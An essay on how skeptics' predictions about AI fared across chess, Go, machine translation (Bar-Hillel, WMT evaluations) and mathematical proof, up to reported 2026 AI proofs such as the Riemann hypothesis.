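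Hofstadter gave up the prediction early. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, he spoke to a *New York Times* reporter for a story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". This is exactly the demotion AI researchers complain about, but Hofstadter made it openly, fifteen months before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov. He also said he now put music and literature above chess, and would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. At the 2014 meeting with Google researchers, he said he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

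In his review, Ernest Davis rejected Hofstadter's prediction but defended the idea behind it. He wrote that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, if he was remembering honestly. He expected that a little more speed, some fine-tuning and one or two clever search techniques might soon produce a program that could beat anyone, and within about a year one did. His defence of the idea is weaker, because he rested it on Kasparov's win in 1996 but added that the essential point would remain if the next program won. If a win for Kasparov supports the idea, a loss ought to count at least a little against it. Davis's better evidence was that Deep Blue could not answer the question of whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one, which showed what the program lacked regardless of who won.

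Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, told his introductory class in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that the match had proved him and many others wrong. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as single neurons are not.

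McDermott imagined a grandmaster who plays well by comparing the position with 10,000 positions studied before. The grandmaster is not aware of the comparison, so the right position "just occurs" and everyone admires the insight. A computer that worked through the same 10,000 positions would look plodding. He concluded that saying Deep Blue does not really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings.

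Hofstadter had used the same aeroplane analogy a year earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, so Deep Blue had played chess without thinking. McDermott compared thinking about chess to flying and the human way of doing it to flapping, so Deep Blue had thought about chess, but not in the way humans do. They agreed about what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether "thinking" names a result or a process, which no further match could have settled.

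In MIT Technology Review in 2007, ten years after the match, Dennett went further than McDermott. He thought there was no evidence that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's. He argued that Kasparov's brain had to do its work somehow, and that saying he used "insight" only meant Kasparov did not know how. That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure the methods differ. But Dennett also described Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine, and he offered little support for this except that nobody had proposed another way to do the work.

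Kasparov first doubted the machine, then overestimated it. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He could see that Deep Blue would probably win the pawn back with a better position, but he saw no forced way to do it, and he thought a computer would never make such a move. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described being stunned. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so in its calculations the move was not a sacrifice. This reassured him, and he won the match by exploiting familiar weaknesses of computers.

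In the second game of the 1997 rematch, Kasparov resigned in a position that looked lost but was a draw. Friedel explained on the *NewsHour* that Kasparov had assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. After losing the match, Kasparov guaranteed he would tear Deep Blue to pieces in proper competition, but the two never played again. In 2003 he drew a match with a different program, Deep Junior.

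### Go, where counting was not enough

In 1996 Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, suggested Go as "the new arbitrary measure", along with filling in a tax form without provoking an audit. There was a reason to choose Go, though, since anyone who explained Deep Blue's strength by search was in effect predicting that computers would struggle at it.

A rough calculation shows how much harder Go is than chess for a computer that relies on searching ahead. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion chess positions, enough to look nearly seven moves ahead without clever pruning. Looking equally far ahead in Go takes about 700,000 times as many positions. If computers double in speed every two years, they need almost forty years to make up the difference. Even then they would lack a good way to score the positions they reached. In chess, adding up the value of the pieces gives a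 rough idea of who is winning. Go stones are all alike, and what counts is the territory they will eventually surround.

Hut's guess in 1997 that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go was therefore reasonable for a computer that relied on search alone. He didn't allow for somebody finding another method. AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol nineteen years later, when computers would have been about halfway to the speed that search required, by the two-year rule. The win disproved the forecast of a long wait, but not the explanation that search had been enough for chess.

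The way AlphaGo won also fits Dreyfus's 1965 table surprisingly well, where he wrote that chess and Go called for "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo's networks picked out promising moves, and its tree search counted out what followed from them. The networks learned their judgement from examples, which is how he said people learn whatever they cannot reduce to rules. A program did need something like zeroing in to win at Go, but it could do this without a different sort of computer.

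Simon could have claimed AlphaGo as well. He told the reporter in 1996 that human thought consists of a great capacity for recognition plus selective search, and he admitted that he had not expected brute force to bring computers level at chess. AlphaGo combined recognition with selective search, so it was much closer than Deep Blue to what he had in mind in 1957.

After the match in Seoul, skeptics objected to how AlphaGo had learned and, as Melanie Mitchell did, to how little its skill carried over to other games. In December 2017 its developers described a successor, AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It beat the leading programs in all three. In chess it examined only about a thousandth as many positions a second as its opponent, so search on Deep Blue's scale had been enough for chess but not necessary.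 Mitchell's complaint no longer applied to the learning method, which worked for all three games, but it still applied to the trained programs' skill, because AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each game. It also played tens of millions of practice games, far more than any person could.

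## Translation: has the milestone been reached, and by whose measure?

A translation, unlike a game of Go, has no final score. When a company announces that its program translates as well as a person, a skeptic who denies it may therefore be right or may just be refusing to concede. To tell which, we need to know what the skeptic counted as good translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained his standard in a series of papers between 1951 and 1971.

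Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation himself. According to his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year, and he thought much of that effort had the wrong aim.

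### Trillions of bits

Bar-Hillel saw ambiguity as the difficulty from the start. *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951) supposes a German sentence of 25 words, each with two English translations in the dictionary, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible English sentences. To choose correctly without human help, he wrote, a machine would need either to know how often words occur together in pairs, triples and longer runs, or to have a "learning" organ. He expected neither in the foreseeable future.

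Two years later, in *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, or programming techniques that let the machine learn, or some combination of the two. Today's language models have both. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up

175 billion × 16 = 2.8 trillion bits,

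or 350 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need 10.7 trillion bits at the same precision.

A system that learns well can be smaller. Algharb has 14 billion parameters, or 0.22 trillion bits, though it also uses a scoring program to choose among its drafts. In the 2025 round of WMT, a yearly evaluation run by machine-translation researchers, human judges gave its English-to-Chinese translations 88.4 points out of 100 and a professional agency's 82.1 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

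Bar-Hillel had said what a translation machine would need, but he had not claimed that meeting this need would guarantee success. His 1953 claims about the limits of machines have held up, because he ruled out accurate automatic translation only for the near future.

### The box in the pen

By 1960 Bar-Hillel had replaced this condition with an outright denial, writing that he had an argument amounting almost to a proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". The argument takes up about a page of *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

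In Bar-Hillel's example, little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean something to write with or an enclosure where small children play. Readers know at once that it means a playpen here, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation official whose 1949 memorandum set off much of the research, had proposed that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. In John's story, readers can work out what "pen" means from the surrounding words only because they also know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, and assume that the story is not a dream or a fairy tale.

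A machine given a rule about boxes and pens would still fail on the next example. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appears nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. To cover every case, Bar-Hillel wrote, the machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

He also thought that people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to infer them in the same situations a person would.

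Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world. Macklovitch (1996) reports in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* that by 1995 everyone working on machine translation accepted this. Bar-Hillel's mistake was to assume that people would have to write the knowledge down. Language models acquired much of it from the same text that taught them the languages, and Weaver's plan of looking at more of the surrounding words then worked well. Current models correctly read "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen." This is weak evidence, because the sentence is famous in the field and models have probably seen it, with the answer, in training.

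The argument also has a gap unrelated to how machines learn. Bar-Hillel explained that by "100%" quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, rather than a "heavenly ideal of perfection", and that he was "comparing averages only". But one sentence that defeats every machine doesn't show how machines compare with translators on average. Suppose a machine mistranslates every sentence of this kind and no others, and they make up one sentence in a thousand. If a qualified translator gets one sentence in a hundred wrong through haste or tiredness, the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes. Bar-Hillel needed to know how common such sentences are, but he admitted that he had no idea and that a whole article might contain none.

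One warning in his 1960 survey has held up better, and it describes a problem chatbot users know well. He feared programs that print smooth, grammatical text in which perhaps one sentence in twenty is wrong, because readers would have few clues to which one. He called this low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise".

### From "never" to "for whom?"

Bar-Hillel made his strongest claim in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), written for the Times Literary Supplement, where he said that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He called speculation about learning machines premature at best, although learning was one of the two routes he had listed nine years earlier. He declined to discuss literary translation, saying he was not qualified.

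In his defense, he also said the field was unlikely to escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach", and training neural networks on text was certainly a radical change. But he then called complete automation "wholly utopian" without attaching that condition.

His claim had grown stronger over the years. He had first set a condition about storage and learning, but later said "never", blaming the machines' lack of background knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus made an equally strong claim in 1965, when he listed the translation of natural language among the "totally intractable" tasks.

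In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It found no shortage of human translators, and US funding for machine translation research fell sharply afterwards. ALPAC's wording was more careful than Bar-Hillel's "never", because it described only what people could foresee in 1966.

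In 1971 Bar-Hillel still thought that trying to match a good human translator had "led to a dead end". But in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, he admitted that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". Whether a translation is good enough depends on the reader and the situation, so he made the user "the first and final judge". He changed his standard openly, long before any machine came close to meeting the old one. The new standard was easier for machines to meet, but it also made it harder to say when they had succeeded.

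The enthusiasts' predictions did worse in the short run. Bar-Hillel took part in a study for the US Air Force whose report, Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, concluded that quality translations were achievable in the near future. When Macklovitch decided to "call in the bets" twenty-four years later, he estimated that machines had at most 5 per cent of the world translation market and judged that Bar-Hillel's predictions had largely come true. He was helping to develop a tool for human translators, so he had a stake in the question, but few people in 1995 would have disputed his description of the market.

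### Hofstadter tests Google Translate

Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In January 2018 Douglas Hofstadter tested it for an essay in *The Atlantic*. ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) reposted the essay. One test passage described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google's "sa voiture et sa voiture" lost the contrast. A French speaker would add "à lui" and "à elle", meaning "of his" and "of hers". In a German passage about university life after the First World War, the author wrote that women scientists were out of the question for academic posts. Google's English version lost the point of the sentence because it didn't mention that the scientists were women.

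Hofstadter's critics did not defend the general quality of Google's translations. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) argued that Hofstadter was badly wrong in places, but granted that the program did not usually match even good human translators. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) defended the program on one example, a Chinese passage by Yang Jiang. Hofstadter was therefore right in 2018 to deny that machines had matched good translators.

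Hofstadter later granted that the programs had improved. Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022) quotes him saying so as he tested them on nonsense, a year before he changed his mind about AI more broadly. Current language models handle the French and German sentences, but he published his own translations alongside Google's, so the models may have learned from them.

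New sentences make a better test. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023) presents sentences collected since 2016 and tested in March 2023 on Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and others. The systems had improved steadily but still failed on plenty of easy sentences. The list includes only failures, so it cannot show how common they are.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Two months after Hofstadter's essay, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores judges gave to human and machine translations. This is a weak definition, because a small enough test will seldom find a significant difference even when a real one exists. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

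Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed Microsoft's translations to professional translators. When the translators compared single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version 50 per cent of the time and the human's 41 per cent, with the rest ties. That difference was not statistically significant. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine's version 37 per cent of the time and the human's 52 per cent, which was a significant difference. Some mistakes only show up across sentences, such as when a program calls the same office "the bureau" in one line and "the agency" in the next.

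Antonio Toral and colleagues found another flaw. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English for the test, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, human translators did better than the machine. Professional translators also saw a bigger gap between human and machine translations than other judges did.

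These critics tested Microsoft's own claim, that a machine could translate Chinese news into English as well as people, more carefully than Microsoft had. They were not moving the goalposts, because their objections to the test would have been just as valid if the machine had lost, and a better program could pass the improved test.

### Whole documents in 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation met most of these objections. The organizers used only texts that their authors had written in the source language, mostly picked the hardest ones, and showed the judges whole documents. For most languages, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Professional agencies provided the human translations. These are some of the average scores:

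| Translation | Human translators | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The 2025 evaluation compared human and machine translations in 15 language pairs. The human translations beat every machine in five pairs, tied with the best machines in one, and lost to at least one machine in the other nine. Different people judged each language, so scores are not comparable across languages. In 2024, human translations were in the top group in seven of eleven pairs, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, though the languages and texts were different.

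The choice of judges may still affect the results, as it did in 2018. In six language pairs, the judges were professional translators, or translators and linguists working for Microsoft. Human translations won four of these and tied one, and machine translations won only English to Chinese, where the judges agreed poorly with one another. In the other nine pairs, the judges were bilingual users of a crowdsourcing platform or staff and students of Charles University in Prague, and machine translations won eight. The two groups also covered different languages, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the judges.

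A recheck of one language, Serbian, suggests that the machines' lead is partly real. The original judges had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors, so a researcher with experience of human translation judged 40 documents again. The human translation was better than its official score suggested, about level with GPT-4.1, but clearly worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 15 translated passages had no errors, of which Gemini produced seven, another system five and the human translators three.

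In 1960 Bar-Hillel offered to find printed Russian sentences that any proposed program would turn into gibberish or get wrong. He could probably still find such sentences for the best machine, but he would also find some that the human translators get wrong. By the standard he chose, the average qualified translator, machines had reached the milestone for some languages by 2025 and were close for others. His 1962 claim that they would "never approach" human quality was false even for Icelandic, where the machine was ten points behind.

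### Novels and small languages

Literary texts got the highest scores in 2025, which surprised the organizers. The best system scored 98 out of 100 on them in both Japanese and Chinese. But the English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers had not selected for difficulty. They pointed out that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but misses the author's voice. Their human translations had not had the careful editing that a published novel gets. These scores therefore do not show that machines can match a published literary translation.

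In the Serbian recheck, the researcher also marked passages that read especially naturally while keeping the meaning. These made up about 4.2 per cent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 per cent in Gemini's. GemTrans, a middle-ranked program, had the most, at 5.7 per cent, but it also made many grammatical errors. The human translation was not clearly ahead on style, but this was one judge's reading of 40 documents.

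Results vary greatly for languages with little written text. Gemini beat the human translators into Bhojpuri, which people speak in northern India and Nepal. In Maasai, an East African language, Gemini had a small but statistically significant lead over the human translators. That ranking alone is misleading, because Gemini scored only 9.8 out of 100 and the human translators 9.6. The organizers called the Maasai translations largely unusable. Systems often wrote in Swahili instead, and the judges hardly agreed with one another.

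Automatic scoring can be badly wrong about translations into some languages. Programs that score translations ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote in standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and the scoring programs do not usually check for that. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had also trained it to score well on similar programs.

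### The 2026 evaluation

Translation tests go out of date quickly. In *North Small Translate* (2026), developers at Cohere describe a widely used older test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than WMT's 2026 test. According to *In the Blind* (2026), human judges of the newer test marked 561,481 errors in translations by 48 systems, weak ones included, and graded almost half of the errors as major.

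The meaning of "human translation" has also changed. According to WMT (2026), the reference translations are machine output that people have corrected, or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked the 2026 entries and put corrected machine translations first, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper acknowledges that the judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, and that only human judges can settle the question. In 1962 Bar-Hillel thought it likely that a machine and a human editor together would match human translators and occasionally beat them.

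## Mathematical proof: do the fallback claims predict anything?

People can argue for years about whether a machine translates well, but a proof checker can confirm a proof within hours. A new proof can therefore refute, on a specific date, the claim that machines cannot prove a certain kind of theorem. Between 2024 and 2026 this happened to several distinguished mathematicians. Skeptics then made fallback claims, only some of which a later result could refute.

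### The argument from Gödel

The most ambitious claim is that no computer could ever do everything a mathematician does. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued for it in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that covers ordinary arithmetic, never contradicts itself, and has proofs that a program can check. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If G had a proof in F, F would also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. Since F never contradicts itself, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

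Lucas turned this against the idea that minds are machines:

1. Suppose that F proves exactly what a certain mathematician can establish.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition. The same thing happens whatever F is.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave before Lucas published, is that step 3 claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F never contradicts itself*, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F, which is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, is consistent. People can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction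 in them in 1902. Gödel also proved that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was such a machine could not prove it either.

By 1994 Penrose had reached a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not discover truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound. This leaves open that they might follow a procedure that sometimes errs, or one too complicated for anyone to recognize as sound. Penrose found both possibilities hard to believe, but they are easier to believe now that language models can do research mathematics, because these are programs that make mistakes and follow no axioms anyone can write down. Gödel's theorems do not rule out that a computer could implement the mind, as the philosopher Wesley Wrigley argues in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*.

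Penrose went further than Searle, who allowed that a computer might behave exactly as if it understood Chinese. Penrose thought no computer could even simulate what the brain does when it understands something, because the physics involved is not computable. A computer that imitated a mathematician should therefore eventually be distinguishable from a real one. One of his examples was a chess position in which White has far fewer pieces but is safe behind an unbroken wall of pawns, and can draw by moving the king back and forth. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, used a pawn to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game.

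That is evidence about one program from the early 1990s. Penrose named no mathematical task that would defeat every program, and the argument from Gödel does not supply one. Lean's rules are a formal system like F. A program that wrote out every possible text in order of length, and had Lean check each one, would eventually reach every theorem that Lean can confirm, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. So no proof in Lean, even of the Riemann hypothesis, can contradict the argument from Gödel. Human proofs do not support the argument, since as far as anyone knows a checker could confirm them too.

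Machine proofs count against Penrose's broader view that mathematics requires a kind of understanding no computer can simulate. If he were right, one would expect programs to get stuck on hard problems, and certainly on a conjecture that experts had failed to settle for 167 years.

Penrose has kept his view that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. He explains why in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the physics institute posted in November 2026. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the proofs of 2026, so others have guessed at his response. In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong asked AI models what Penrose might say requires understanding, and one suggested inventing a new mathematical framework. If Penrose said that himself, a machine could refute him by inventing one.

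### Two computer proofs from before language models

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that none of the arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

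Some mathematicians objected that nobody could check the computer's part of the four-colour proof by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that calling the result a theorem would change what "theorem" means. Others complained that the proof taught them nothing about why four colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, announced a version that proof-checking software had verified. This answered the doubts about the calculation but did not provide the explanation that others wanted.

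The Robbins problem, from the 1930s, asks whether three particular equations are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that they are. The program had found the argument itself rather than checking cases for a human one, and the proof was short enough to check by hand. But its formulas were so hard to follow that the mathematician Louis Kauffman later worked out a more readable version.

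A mathematician may say in 2026 that a proof is worth little until people understand it, but others made the same demand fifty years ago. It may be a bad demand, but nobody invented it to deny credit to language models.

### From FrontierMath to First Proof

Early doubts about language models were mostly about whether they could solve hard problems. In November 2024 the institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and the best models solved less than 2 per cent of them. The leading mathematician Terence Tao thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". About six weeks later OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved a quarter of them, although Epoch's own test of the released version found about a tenth. By autumn 2026 the best models solved nearly all of the problems, so Tao's forecast was wrong. However,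 FrontierMath mostly asks for answers that a program can check, so a high score does not show that a model can write a proof.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the skeptics were right to dispute this. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the announcement. By February 2026, however, a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, had used AI to solve one of Erdős's problems, which contradicted the broader claim that models only find what people have already published.

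That month eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, for which they chose ten lemmas, minor theorems on the way to larger ones, from their own unpublished work. They gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. The public models that the team tried wrote confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the immediate lesson was that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team, said the correct solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

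But a month later, OpenAI's unreleased model appeared to have solved five of the problems and Google's six, and together they had at least partly solved as many as eight, according to *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). Google said that no human had intervened, while OpenAI had used feedback from experts.

Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for resisting hype, said the performance was higher than he had expected. But he had forecast that *publicly available* models would produce two or three correct solutions. Those models solved two, and outside groups that combined several of them solved one more, so he was right. People who test a public model and then write about what "AI" cannot do may already be out of date, because the companies have better models that they have not released.

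Litt said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with mistakes buried deep in tedious calculations. This complaint is compatible with eight solutions, and it usefully predicted that people would soon struggle to check all the proofs. That same spring, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared the results to finishing graduate school.

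### Search, steering and new theory

A row of 100 points spaced one unit apart has 99 pairs exactly one unit apart, and a ten-by-ten grid of the same points has 180. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that as the number of points grows, even the best arrangement gives only slightly more such pairs than points. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics, to build arrangements with far more such pairs. Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to this standard.

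The neuroscientist Erik Hoel responded in The Intrinsic Perspective with *But Dumbo could already fly?*, subtitled "100% pure human copium". He admitted that new knowledge of this kind had been "the highest bar" for him and many others, and that the model had cleared it. But he asked whether the result showed that the new model was any better than the old ones. A mathematician had got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find the same disproof after telling it that a disproof existed. OpenAI might also have tried many problems and announced the one that worked.

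This is a fair demand. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of solving any given open problem, and a company tries 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A single success is therefore weak evidence until people know how often the model failed. Hoel's point about ChatGPT 5.5 is less comforting for skeptics, though, because it implies that a public model was already capable of historic mathematics and nobody had noticed. He also asked why, if models were so close, "tons more math problems" were not being solved. More soon were, and in October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

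Suspicion of some of the October work was justified. Torres describes a paper in which three researchers found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. When an AI model translates an argument into Lean, it may prove the theorem in a different way, and the Lean check then doesn't show whether the written argument is correct.

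Another fallback claim was that models are good mainly at finding counterexamples. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a result that fitted this claim well: Anthropic's AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. If a polynomial in one variable has the same non-zero slope everywhere, its graph is a straight line, so each output comes from exactly one input. The conjecture extends this to several variables, with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant in place of the slope. The counterexample's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point. Anyone with the formula can check this by calculation.

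Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, was delighted, but he told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof because language models fill gaps with plausible padding. He also said in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that machines asked to pose mathematical questions produced "abysmal" ones, meaning boring, obviously true or obviously false.

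There is less evidence on whether models can choose good questions than on whether they can answer them. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes a young mathematician who uploaded recent papers in his field and asked models for follow-up research questions, with results that surprised everyone present. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude made no progress on the hypothesis and turned to a related question, the share of these zeros that can be proved to lie on the line. It raised this share from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

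Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) bears on the claim that models need human steering. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. After a staff member asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the human contribution was mostly "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The staff member had to push Claude to continue but did not need to know any number theory.

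James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, praised the result in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, but saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic said much the same. A proof appeared three months later, but Maynard was less wrong than this suggests, because his claim was about particular methods. Alpöge traces the proof to other ideas, starting with an announcement by OpenAI in October.

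The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author made the most careful of the summer's fallback claims, naming something AI had not yet done without calling it impossible. In Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), they sorted the year's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They wrote that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. They expected one to do so, and guessed it would be "sooner rather than later".

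### Reactions to the Riemann proof

Hardly anyone expected the proof in November. A week earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting about 2035, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The problem was also a better test than most earlier ones. People had been naming it for decades as the one to watch, so nobody could say that a company had tried many problems, failed at most of them, and picked this one afterwards.

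In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls telling someone at dinner the night before not to be sure that a proof would take several more years. An AI proof had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line, which narrowed the range of their real parts from between 0 and 1 to between 1/8 and 7/8. Aaronson notes that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had one.

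Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He then made several distinct claims in Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*

Marcus said that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Alpöge's statement partly supports this. Alpöge chose the simplified setting in which the key ideas first worked and found the right analogy for the full problem, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert therefore steered the proof, but this does not show that Claude needed the help. That question has become hard to settle, because future models may learn the proof in training. ChatGPT 5.5's disproof of Erdős's conjecture has a similar weakness, since the model started with the information that there was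 something to find. Marcus could have made a testable claim by predicting that the next problem of this size would also need an expert guide.

He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, describing both as brute force that did not generalize. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude can do many other things, such as writing letters and computer programs. Alpöge's account also doesn't sound much like brute force. The step that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" was a single suggestion by Claude about how long a chain of constructions should be.

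Marcus had a stronger argument about Lean. He pointed out that the proof depended on a checker and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which medicine and business do not have. In 2024 he had predicted that methods with reliable checks would help mathematics more than other fields, a prediction that could have failed but has held up so far. Kucharski's *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, from earlier in 2026, makes a similar argument. Skeptics who make it should name the tasks outside mathematics that they expect machines to keep failing.

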